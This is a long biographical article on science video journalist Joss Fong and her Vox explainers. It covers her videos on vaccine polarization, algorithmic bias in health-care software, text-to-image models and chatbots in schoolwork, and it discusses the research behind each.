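# Joss Fong: Vox video journalist and co-founder of Howtown

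## From science writing to Vox's video team

Joss Fong is an American science journalist who makes explainer videos, which are short nonfiction videos that each use narration, graphics and evidence to answer one question and require no prior knowledge. She helped found the video team at the news website Vox in 2014, and in 2024 she and Adam Cole started Howtown, a YouTube channel about how researchers know what they know.

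### Early career

Media Matters for America, a left-wing group that monitors conservative news outlets, hired Fong out of college, and she stayed four years. She started by listening to Rush Limbaugh's radio broadcasts and later moved on to the Fox News morning programme *Fox & Friends*, according to the 2025 newsletter article *Why the best journalists on YouTube are all former Vox employees*. Her last post at Media Matters was energy and environment editor, according to a short biography from the environmental magazine Ensia. By then she was burned out on politics and decided to cover science.

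Fong enrolled in New York University's Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program, a master's course, intending to work for magazines. She also interned at *Scientific American*. In 2013, partway through the course, she switched to video. She explained in *Learning for a Living*, an interview for the journalism site Storybench, that she had sensed "an oversupply of science writers and an undersupply of science video creators", though she does not know whether that is still true. She gave Mandhani (2022) another reason in *Episode 1* of the interview series *In Sync*: she had found writing "a miserable pursuit", and video looked more playful. When Vox began hiring, she had little to show beyond a handful of clips from a few internships.

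### Vox and the explainer format

Vox went online in April 2014. Ezra Klein, who ran the policy blog Wonkblog at the *Washington Post*, had asked the paper to fund a site for explanatory journalism, but it declined. He and two colleagues, Matt Yglesias and Melissa Bell, then persuaded Vox Media to pay for it. Joe Posner recalled to Mandhani (2023), in *Episode 10* of the same series, that they thought people found news stories hard to follow. Reporters wrote up the latest development for readers who had missed everything before it, so Vox would explain the story from the beginning.

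Klein hired Posner to work out what that meant on video. Posner had been an animator on documentaries, and on his own he had developed what he called the animated opinion essay, in which he filmed an expert talking and laid drawings and sound effects over the footage to illustrate each point. In one from 2010, the economist Mark Blyth explains European austerity. The first Vox videos were less inventive. Klein interviewed a policy specialist in the office for up to 20 minutes, and Posner animated roughly the first minute.

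Fong had long read Klein and Yglesias, and she wrote to Vox as soon as she heard about it. She believes she was the first person who did. Posner had hundreds of résumés from people with television experience, and hers stood out because it was nothing like them. In June 2014 he made her his first hire. Her title was multimedia producer, and part of her job was making charts for articles.

At first, Fong and Posner would interview a writer about a recent article and set the recorded answers to pictures. But editors judged the writers on how many articles they produced, so Fong felt guilty about taking up their time, and many of the articles had nothing to show on screen. She began researching and writing scripts herself, and asked the writers only to narrate them. In August 2014, while Posner was on his honeymoon, she released "Does Megalodon still exist? Shark Week debunked", a video of about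 three minutes on the extinct giant shark, narrated by the science writer Joseph Stromberg. Fong combined footage from the television event Shark Week with her own animations and charts to show the programme's claim beside the evidence against it. The video went to the top of Reddit's main video forum and became Vox's first viral video. Soon afterwards, the executives let the video team work independently of the newsroom.

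Most competitors put a reporter on camera. Fong told Mandhani that the Vox team chose to work without presenters and rely on narration and motion graphics, meaning animated text, diagrams and charts. Mast, writing up a panel of science video producers for the National Association of Science Writers, described how Fong first made sure she had enough visual material and then built the script around it. If she could neither find nor make the images, she didn't make the video. This approach reflects her belief that viewers understand and remember more when the image corresponds exactly to the narration, though she cites no experiment for it. She also concedes that the match is much harder to achieve when the subject is not a physical object.

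Each producer on the team pitched, wrote, edited and animated their own pieces, instead of following the usual assembly line in which one person writes, another films and a third edits. Fong has said that this was perhaps not the cheapest way to make videos, but it let one person carry an idea from start to finish. As the team grew, she became its script editor. She read every script, tried to settle on a style of writing for video, and eventually put together a training curriculum, for which colleagues recorded short tutorials on what they did best. Phil Edwards, who moved over from the writing staff before the curriculum existed, remembers no training. He taught himself on the job from online tutorials, including one about making maps like Vox's.

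Johnny Harris is the best-known colleague to credit Fong with teaching him. Vox rejected his first application but hired him in early 2015, and he went on to make *Borders*, a travel series with 143 million views. When Vox cancelled the series in 2020, he released a video about the news on his own channel and spent much of it thanking his colleagues. He said that every video on that channel had Fong's fingerprints on it, and that "she taught me how to be a journalist". This is plausible, even allowing for the usual generosity of farewells, because Harris had practised animation and map-making in two earlier jobs but had no background in reporting. Posner gave a similar account, telling Mandhani that Fong started the projects that led to the present Vox format.

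Fong was a senior producer by 2018, when she spoke at the ScienceWriters meeting, and a senior editorial producer by 2022, when she appeared on the podcast Opinion Science. During her time at Vox, its YouTube channel reached 11 million subscribers and 3 billion views, according to *Joss Fong*, a speaker biography from Festival del Giornalismo. In January 2025, the trade publication *Press Gazette* published a better measure of quality, each news publisher's average views per video. Vox came first with 2 million, and the runner-up had 1.3 million. Dozens of people made those videos, so the figures reflect the format more than Fong's own work. She gives much of the credit to executives who left the team alone, and remembers resisting pressure to chase Facebook views, which she considered fake.

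The audience was large, but YouTube advertising did not cover the cost of reaching it, so Vox looked to streaming companies for money. Netflix began showing *Explained*, a series in the Vox format, in 2018, and YouTube later paid for *Glad You Asked*, which put the journalists on camera. For *Explained*, Fong made "Designer DNA", released on 23 May 2018, about CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that lets scientists cut and alter DNA. CRISPR may treat disease when used on a patient's body, but changes to sperm, eggs or embryos pass to later generations. The episode also covers enhancement, and distinguishes uses such as choosing a child's eye colour from choosing for intelligence, which remained science fiction. Fong said that she and the executive producer, Claire Gordon, thought laying out the ethical questions was at least as important as explaining the technique. She wanted viewers to question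 their own values while knowing which uses were feasible.

The episode won a $5,000 Gold Award in the 2018 science journalism awards run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and endowed by the Kavli Foundation. Kavli Foundation's *2018 AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award Winners Named* (2018) lists it in the television category for reports of 20 minutes or less, with David Seekamp, Rubab Shakir and Laura Bult as co-winners. Fong was proud of the series but did not want to move into television. She found big productions slow and wasteful, and thought she could do something quicker and perhaps more creative on YouTube.

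### The video on conservatives and the Covid vaccine

When Storybench asked Fong which work made her proudest, she chose a Vox video from the pandemic, "How American conservatives turned against the vaccine," over her work on Howtown, which she felt she was still figuring out. The video came out in February 2022 and has 15 charts in 15 minutes.

She starts by asking why many of Donald Trump's most dedicated supporters refused the COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines were developed faster than any before them, while Trump was president, and he took three doses himself. By the spring of 2021, Americans could get them free. They did not stop the virus from spreading, but they were highly effective against hospitalisation and death, and many of the supporters who refused them died.

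Fong printed the charts on paper and walked the viewer through them one at a time. FlowingData's *Stat driven view on how American conservatives shifted against vaccine* (2022) noted with approval that the markers and overhead-projector slides gave the video the look of a 1990s elementary school. The approach suits the material because the viewer has to follow 15 graphs, and each has to make sense before the next one appears.

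The video's description, which survives in full in BetaSeries' *How American conservatives turned against the vaccine*, a listing on a French television site, links to the data. Several kinds of evidence are there, and they do different work in the argument:

- Mortality and vaccination figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, include death rates by vaccination status. They bear on whether refusing the vaccine cost lives.
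- Surveys by KFF, a health policy research organisation, cover who had taken the vaccine, how well party allegiance predicted it, and where people got their information.
- Articles from NPR and the *New York Times* deal with Covid deaths in Trump-voting parts of the country.
- Two Pew Research Center reports from January 2020, one on the measles vaccine and one on trust in news sources, give a baseline from before the pandemic took hold in the United States.
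- Polls by Reuters/Ipsos and ABC News track opinion about the virus and the vaccine.

Fong names misinformation on social media and Fox News as obvious explanations, along with the election of Joe Biden, which put a Democrat in charge while the vaccines were being handed out. Her central point is that hesitant conservatives had largely made up their minds before any vaccine was available and before Trump lost the election, so Biden's presidency may have hardened their refusal but did not start it.

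Fong suggested an earlier cause, which the blog kottke.org highlighted in *How American Conservatives Turned Against the Vaccine*. In February and March 2020, Trump, Fox News and other prominent conservative voices told their audiences that journalists and liberal politicians were exaggerating the threat. On this account, people who accepted that view of the disease therefore had little reason to want a vaccine months later, or to wear a mask, and good reason to resent being made to.

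Fong sets that moment among larger forces, which Online Journalism Awards' *How American conservatives turned against the vaccine* summarises. The pandemic arrived in an election year, when partisan polarization was already getting worse under an especially divisive president. Americans had also been splitting into separate news audiences since the rise of Fox News, and algorithmic feeds, above all Facebook's, had in some cases deepened that split. She concludes that polarization is nearly impossible to stop once it is under way, even for the politicians who benefited from it, and her best illustration is Trump's own vaccination.

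The timing argument is strong against explanations that begin in 2021, but weaker as a way of clearing the media, since Fox News is both one of the "obvious culprits" and part of the third force. These two roles are compatible if early coverage playing down the virus mattered more than later coverage attacking the vaccine. Survey data cannot easily separate the effects of the two, though, because people who distrusted the official account may have sought out the channel that agreed with them. The comparisons of places are also limited, because a higher death rate in Trump-voting counties does not show that Trump voters were the ones who died, and those counties may differ in age or in access to hospitals. Surveys that record each person's party and vaccination status partly address this problem.

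Fong also interviewed researchers and people who had lost relatives to Covid, and the video's description invites donations in memory of two people, Philly Baird and Phil Valentine. In an earlier video, made while huge numbers of people were dying in New York City, she explained how to read Covid mortality statistics. She designed that video like a memorial exhibition, with pictures of Americans who had died.

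Fong values the vaccine video partly for its tone. She told Storybench that viewers will see "a real good faith effort to understand" and nothing condescending or scolding. She had satisfied her own curiosity and helped others understand why people were dying unnecessarily. A conservative viewer who knew she had spent four years at Media Matters might have doubted her good faith, and for that viewer the links to the data matter more than the tone. The Online Journalism Awards judges singled out those links when they gave the video the 3M Truth in Science Award for small and medium newsrooms.

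### Other awards and departure from Vox

Fong won a second AAAS Kavli award for her reporting on Covid-19, according to her Festival del Giornalismo biography. The International Center for Journalists' Knight Awards have also recognized her, according to the Sloan Film Summit, where she has been a guest. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list her as a 2025 award winner among independent science communicators for her work since Vox. The submitted work included a Howtown video on how researchers decide which animals are sentient.

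By the end of 2022, Posner had left to run video at the news start-up Semafor, and Estelle Caswell, who made the music series *Earworm*, had also left, leaving Fong as the last of the original group. She continued making videos, on subjects including generative AI, until late 2023, when Vox announced that it would cut the video team by half. She said in the newsletter article that she decided to leave after the announcement because the period when the team could do what it wanted was over.

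No public account gives the exact day Fong left Vox. Video Consortium's *Joss Fong*, a member profile, lists nine years there. Counting from June 2014, she would have completed nine years in mid-2023 and ten in June 2024. The layoffs came in late 2023 and Howtown began in March 2024, so she left at the end of 2023 or in the first weeks of 2024.

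## Glad You Asked and its episode on biased algorithms

*Glad You Asked* came about because *Explained* had done well on Netflix. Other platforms then asked Vox for a different series with the same sensibility, Fong recalled to Mandhani. YouTube Originals, YouTube's commissioning arm, agreed to pay for one. It was one of several shows YouTube funded to promote learning, according to Tubefilter's *Journalists Seek Answers To YouTube Users' Burning Questions In Upcoming Vox Original* (2019).

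The team originally planned to base each episode on a question from a particular viewer. They collected plenty of good questions, but the plan didn't get through YouTube's approval process, which made the title seem odd. "It's like no one asked," Fong said. According to Tubefilter, the published series instead took its subjects from popular YouTube searches.

TheTVDB's *Glad You Asked* lists two seasons of ten episodes each, with their dates and hosts. The first season ran on YouTube Premium, a paid subscription service, with five episodes released on 8 October 2019 and five on 8 January 2020. Fong, Cleo Abram, Christophe Haubursin and Alex Clark hosted it. The second season was free on Vox's channel. It opened with five episodes about race, released daily from 30 March 2021, and the other five came out together on 28 July. Clark no longer hosted, but Fabiola Cineas, Vox's lead race reporter,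 and Lee Adams, from the Vice series *Minority Reports*, joined, according to Black Film and TV's *YouTube Originals Launches Season Two of "Glad You Asked"*.

Vox's usual videos had a narrator and no presenter. In Glad You Asked, the journalists appeared on camera as they looked into a subject. An episode might have one or two shoots on location, an expert interview, and a studio scene in which the hosts acted out data with objects or their own bodies. Fong wanted fewer facts than in a normal Vox video, so that viewers would remember at least one moment. She also hoped the hosts would voice their doubts, such as whether to trust a promising study with a small sample, though she thought the team was still struggling to make those conversations genuine.

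Fong hosted five episodes. In "Why Do We Cry?" she used a spreadsheet in which she had logged every time she cried. Others covered city noise and the ethics of flying. She cared most about "Is Beauty Culture Hurting Us?", the one she hosted with Abram, about the pressure that a flood of images puts on women. YouTube had to approve each subject, and she credited it with allowing one about its own platform, which she called "a very algorithmically-driven trap for girls".

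Fong did not enjoy being on screen, but she thought it was more honest for journalists to show who they were than to let viewers imagine an "objective, magical, rational brain floating in a jar". Her best-known episode on AI challenges a similar belief, that machines are objective.

### "Are We Automating Racism?"

The 23-minute episode, in which Fong examined bias in software, came out on 31 March 2021. In "How Racist Am I?", released the day before, Abram had asked her fellow hosts to admit to their own biased behaviour, and Fong remembered shaking during the shoot. *How Do Algorithms Become Biased?*, a notice on kottke.org, lists Fong's three questions for the software episode: why people think technology is neutral, how algorithms become biased, and how to fix them before they cause harm.

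Many people have turned to technology in the hope of taking racism and sexism out of decisions, partly because they know their own judgement is unreliable. According to Popular Sociology's *Automating Racism*, the episode argues that once people believe technology is neutral, they tend not to question it, and so they overlook the human choices that went into making it.

Fong counters this belief with everyday failures. *Is Technology Ever Neutral?*, a post on an Emory University course blog, lists several from the episode: face recognition that works less well on darker skin, soap dispensers that fail to detect darker hands, beauty filters that lighten skin, and a Twitter tool that cropped photos in favour of lighter faces.

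These failures do not all have the same cause. A soap dispenser's failures come from the sensor someone chose and whose hands they decided to test it on. Face recognition instead depends on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples, called training data, rather than following rules written by hand. If most of the faces in the training data are white, the software has fewer examples of other faces to learn from. More data does not always help. Crime statistics, another of the episode's examples, partly reflect where the police chose to look for crime.

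Twitter's image-cropping tool learned from recordings of where people's eyes went when they looked at pictures, Good Morning America reported. The software scored every region of a new photo and centred the preview on the highest score. In 2020, users complained that it was cutting out Black faces. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* described the company's own check, which had found no racial bias. Twitter had put two faces from different groups into one image, noted which face scored higher, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups.

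Seven weeks after Fong's episode, Twitter published a new study that did find bias. The tool departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women, according to Reuters' *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people* (2021). The company concluded that users should choose for themselves how to crop their photos. The study supported Fong's example, although the 4% effect is smaller than a viewer might expect from the most striking pictures.

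### The health-care algorithm

The most serious example in the episode concerns who gets extra medical care. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients at highest risk. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Stoyanovich and Wood assign the study to data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

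The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The software used one year's insurance claims to give each patient a risk score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, the Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and the white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the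 gap closed. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developers had left race out of the data, but the software was still biased because of what they had built it to predict. They used the cost of care as a proxy for sickness, which is hard to measure, because insurers record every payment and sicker people generally need more treatment. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year.

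Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that transport, jobs and childcare make it harder for poorer patients to see a doctor, and that discrimination and distrust also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

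In an invented example, Ann is white and Beth is Black, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Ann sees all her specialists, and her care costs $9,000 a year. Beth cannot easily leave work, so she misses appointments, and her care costs $7,200. Software that predicts spending well will predict higher costs for Ann next year too. If the cut-off is a predicted $8,000, Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not, even though they are equally sick and nobody entered their race.

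The study also explains why the developers could have missed the problem. Its test for bias is whether patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

If Y is cost, the scores nearly meet this condition. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, the scores are far from meeting it. A company that checked its predictions only against spending would have found little wrong.

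Doctors also didn't correct much of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients in each band whom a model trained on health predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%. Twitter could hand cropping back to people, but here people were already making most of the final decisions.

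### Fixing the algorithm

The answer to Fong's third question is at least partly encouraging here. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
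|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. But the resulting group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

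The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company kept the same kind of algorithm but had it predict an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A better target would give Beth a fairer chance of a nurse, but she would still have trouble getting to her appointments. The new proxy can also repeat a version of the old mistake, because the records include only conditions that someone has diagnosed. If nobody has found Beth's anaemia because she missed appointments, she has three recorded conditions to Ann's four and ranks below her again. The programme is also still based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from it, which ranking patients by sickness cannot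 test.

Better measurement cannot settle every dispute about fairness. Stoyanovich and Wood pair the study with an essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who argue that more accurate predictive policing would still face many of the same ethical objections. They also assign a paper by Loftus and others that discusses COMPAS, a score for predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that the score's errors fell unequally on different racial groups. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Mathematicians have since proved that, outside special cases such as perfect prediction, no score can satisfy both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, so someone has to choose between them even with better data.

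*Is Technology Ever Neutral?* calls for regulation after describing the episode's case for optimism, which is that people can readily track and quantify bias in a machine. The health-care study supports this, but it also shows how much measuring bias depends on access. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which most outside researchers lack because companies keep such systems secret. Even access isn't always enough, since Twitter had full access to its own cropping tool and still found no racial bias the first time it checked.

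## Two Vox videos on generative AI

Fong made two explainers for Vox about generative AI. The first, from June 2022, is about pictures, and much of it explains how the software works. The second, from December 2023, is about schoolwork, and most of it is about the people who use the software.

### The explainer on text-to-image models

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. When Fong's video came out, few people could use the best of these models. OpenAI had announced DALL-E in January 2021 and later a more realistic successor, but had not released either to the public. Willison noted in *The AI that creates any picture you want, explained* that the video appeared shortly before OpenAI widened access and months before the release of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download. James Gurney, an illustrator who appears in the video, credits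 Fong as its producer in *A Good Explainer on AI Art* (2022), a post on his blog, Gurney Journey.

Fong starts in 2015, when software could caption pictures and some researchers wondered whether they could instead generate pictures from captions. They wanted new scenes rather than the existing images a search engine retrieves, so they asked the model for things that would not have been in its training data, such as a green school bus. It produced a green blob of 32 by 32 pixels, according to the transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site.

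Artists had sold AI-generated work before 2022, but each model could make only one kind of picture. A model trained on portraits, for example, could not make landscapes. Mario Klingemann, whose installation of morphing portraits went to auction at Sotheby's, told Fong that he had to collect a set of images and train his own model on them. The newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images taken from the internet, along with text such as descriptions website owners add for blind visitors. They can respond to almost any prompt, but Klingemann could no longer train one on his own computer.

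The description published with Vox's *The text-to-image revolution, explained* compares the arrival of text-to-image tools to the invention of the camera. The tools remove the technical labour of making a picture, so the important skills are having ideas, describing them well and choosing among the results. Fong shows people using Midjourney, a service that returned pictures in under a minute. They had learned to add the name of a film lens or a decade to a prompt, and one had made about 7,000 images.

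### Bananas, balloons and latent space

Fong tells viewers that a new image comes from the model's latent space, the many-dimensional mathematical space in which a model represents what it has learned, with similar things close together. The software doesn't search its training data for related pictures and copy some of the pixels, as viewers might assume.

She builds up to this idea with bananas and balloons. A computer receives a picture as a list of numbers for red, green and blue, so it needs a way to get from those numbers to "banana". Measuring yellowness separates a banana from a red balloon but not from a yellow one, so Fong adds a second axis for roundness. Then she finds a fairly round banana and a balloon that isn't round, so she adds a third for shininess, because balloons usually have a shiny spot.

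If each quality gets a score from 0 to 1, a curled-up banana might score (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) and a yellow balloon (0.9, 0.8, 0.9). The third score is the main difference between them.

A deep-learning model learns its own measurements, because nobody could choose enough by hand to cover everything people might ask for. It practises matching captions to pictures and is adjusted over many rounds until it does this well. Fong says the resulting space has more than 500 dimensions, most of which people would not recognise or have names for. Gurney found this intriguing because it means nobody can tell exactly which features a model extracts when a user types an artist's name.

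The regions of the space still make sense. One holds bananas, another holds the colours and textures of 1960s photographs, and snow globes lie somewhere between snow and globes. A prompt such as "a banana inside a snow globe from 1960" leads to a point that combines these features. Fong calls that point a recipe for a possible image.

The lesson works because the viewer sees each measurement fail before Fong adds the next. Latent space has no physical parts to film, so she measured fruit, which fits her taste for concrete things. She told Posner in Video Consortium's *Joss Fong and Adam Cole on Building New Audiences* (2024) that she tends to dislike metaphors and wants to know "where are the gears?"

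Diffusion then turns the recipe into a picture, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To train such a model, engineers take a real picture and mix noise into it:

noisy picture = a × original picture + b × noise

They repeat this with a smaller *a* and a larger *b* until almost nothing but noise is left. At each noise level, the model takes the noisy picture and its caption and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, estimates how much of it doesn't fit the prompt, removes a little and repeats. The starting noise is different each time, so the same prompt gives a different picture.

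Fong simplifies the process by describing the prompt as picking a point in latent space before diffusion begins. DALL-E 2 works roughly like that, but Stable Diffusion uses the prompt at every step. Its engineers also use "latent space" to mean the compressed form of the picture from which the model removes noise. The video is still a good guide to how a model relates words to images.

### Do the pictures come from the training data?

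Fong's statement that a generated image "doesn't come from the training data" is right about the mechanism, since the model has no folder of pictures to search, but it is too strong as a general rule. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. They found 109 near-copies of training pictures, about one for every 3,200 captions. Most of those pictures had appeared in the training data at least 100 times. The researchers deliberately chose the pictures most likely to be copied, so the rate for ordinary prompts should be much lower.

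Later experiments mostly support Fong. For *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2024), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate collections of face photographs. With small collections, each model reproduced its own training pictures. With 100,000 photographs each, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly the same new face. They had no training pictures in common, so neither could have been copying.

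But some new pictures are closer to collage than the video suggests. In *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) derived a formula that assembles an image from small patches of many training pictures. The formula predicted the output of simple models very accurately. It was less accurate for models with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Large commercial systems also use attention.

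### Artists, copyright and stereotypes

A user can imitate an artist's style without copying any picture by putting the artist's name in the prompt. Gurney's name was a popular choice. He told Fong that people who publish such images should disclose the prompt and the software, and that artists should be able to "opt in or opt out" of having their work used as training data. Under an opt-in rule, companies must ask first, while an opt-out rule leaves it to each artist to object. European Union law has an opt-out for commercial data mining.

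Gurney was fairly calm about his own prospects, but he expected art buyers to use the software as a cheap source of album covers, concept art and editorial illustration. Other artists were angrier, and later in 2022 Science Friday reported their complaint that companies had scraped billions of images from the web, including artists' work. Vox also published a bonus video in which artists, art historians and others discussed what the technology would mean for people who make images for a living. Vox cautioned in its introduction to the video that predictions of machines replacing workers do not always come true.

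Fong called the copyright questions "completely unresolved", both for the images that go into a model and for those that come out. Courts and officials have since resolved some of them, but the answers differ between countries:

- In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had lawfully bought, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use.
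- In November 2025, a High Court judge in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model does not store them.
- A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.
- The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt is not enough to make someone the author of the resulting picture.

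The London and Munich rulings show why the technical point about memorised images matters. It is hard to call a model a copy if it holds only general patterns, but easier if someone can extract a particular work from it.

Fong also looks at what software picks up from its training data, as she did in her earlier episode on biased algorithms. One interviewee says that asking for a CEO produces an old white man, and that asking for nurses produces only women. The internet favours English and Western ideas, and in one open dataset pornography dominated the images labelled "Asian". Another interviewee calls the technology a mirror held up to society, which understates the problem because a model can exaggerate what it learns. In *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, Nicoletti and Bass of Bloomberg (2023) found that women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges, compared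 with 34% of American judges.

### "AI can do your homework. Now what?"

By late 2023, ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers in text by predicting a plausible sequence of words, had been available to students for a year. Visits to its website peaked in April and then fell, which some people took to mean the fad was over. Fong suggests that the drop may just have been due to the summer holidays. For *AI can do your homework. Now what?* she spoke to students from eighth grade to graduate school, as well as teachers, professors and experts on learning. One student had asked first-year professors to grade essays written by ChatGPT, and every essay got an A or a B.

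Schools could ban chatbots or allow them, and Fong considers a ban first, which would mean blocking websites, running essays through AI detectors and moving written work into the classroom. None of these measures appealed much to the people she met. Students have phones, so blocking a site on school laptops achieves little. One student hated writing midterm papers in class, and a teacher did not want to become a "hall monitor", according to the transcript on the note-taking site Coconote.

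OpenAI told educators that detectors don't work, while the companies selling them said they do. Fong says they work sometimes. They are more accurate on long, unedited passages, and some may be biased against non-native English speakers. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people wrote for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

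Fong advises viewers to check whether a company publishes its error rate, which she could not find for some products. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest work will accuse about five of every 500 students who write their own essays. Some companies instead offer to certify human writing by recording a student's typing and pasting. Fong describes this as surveillance and points out that it does not help with other kinds of assignment.

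People who would allow chatbots often compare them to calculators. The International Baccalaureate, which runs a school diploma used in many countries, made this comparison when it decided against a ban. Fong sees two problems with the comparison. Unlike calculators, chatbots make things up, and students told her about invented quotations and sources. Chatbots can also find a topic, outline the essay, write it and revise it, while a calculator does one narrow job.

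Her interviewees disagreed about which of these uses were wrong. One thought brainstorming was fairly low-risk. Another student described a friend who interrupted a group discussion by saying "Quit thinking. I already looked for it on ChatGPT". The group then wrote the text themselves and did not consider it cheating. Some teachers were also in an awkward position, because they used chatbots to prepare readings and questions for the same classes.

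### Why learning has to be a little hard

Fong turns to research on learning for a better way to decide. She uses GPS almost constantly to get around her city, and she says experiments show that people who follow turn-by-turn directions learn less about the area because they no longer make the decisions.

One of the studies listed with the video is less conclusive than that. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory during Self-Guided Navigation*, tested 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more during those years had a steeper decline in spatial memory. Thirteen people is a very small sample, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use GPS.

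Her main evidence is an experiment in physics teaching at Harvard, which Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues describe in *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning* (2019). They randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two lessons, one on forces in balance and one on fluids. Each group had a polished lecture for one lesson and active learning for the other. In the lecture, the instructor explained how to solve a set of problems. In the active lesson, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. Afterwards, the students rated how much they had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

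After active learning, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They had mistaken the smoothness of the lecture for learning. Fong says the same illusion leads students to reread their notes when they would learn more by quizzing themselves.

Education researchers use the term "desirable difficulties" for effort that feels like struggling but improves learning. Fong worries that chatbots will remove that effort, since students already take struggling as a sign that they are not learning. The physics study did not involve chatbots, so this was a prediction. She advises students to ask whether a prompt makes the work easy or helps them attempt something hard. For example, a student could use a chatbot to get through the difficult passages of a book instead of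 having it summarise the book, or have it criticise an essay draft and then fix the draft themselves instead of having it rewrite the essay.

### What later trials found

Experiments have since supported both the worry and the advice. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it, and did not realise they had learned less. A second version, which gave hints written by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% but did not significantly change exam scores. Edutopia, an education site that covered the research, considers tools that withhold answers promising.

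AI can also hinder learning in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, a distinction similar to Fong's.

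The best evidence for AI tutoring comes from another Harvard physics course, and two of the researchers had worked on the 2019 experiment. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with the active teaching that had worked better than the lecture. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The researchers had told the tutor to reveal one step at a time and supplied correct solutions so that it would not invent any, which avoided both problems Fong had raised. However, the trial covered only two lessons and tested students soon afterwards.

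Human tutors can also take away too much of a student's struggle. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab saw inexperienced tutors who were short of time and did not know what else to say give students the solution. The researchers built Tutor CoPilot, which suggests better responses to the tutor during the lesson.

These trials suggest that the design of the tool matters more than whether schools ban or allow AI. They are less informative about students who don't want to do the work at all. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* describes Einstein, an AI agent whose developers advertise that it will attend lectures, write papers and take tests for a student. Better prompts don't help a student who has handed over the whole course. The Learning Scientists' *Unwanted Ease* argues that students always had easier options, but AI is much easier than any of them, so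 schools have to decide what homework is for.

Fong leaves much of the responsibility with students. At the end of the video, she imagines a student objecting that this is a lot to ask of young people when adults don't know what AI will be like in ten years. "And my response to that is, yeah, it is," she says. Outside these videos, Fong has made no known public statements on AI risk, regulation or using AI in her own work.

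## Howtown, an independent channel about how we know things

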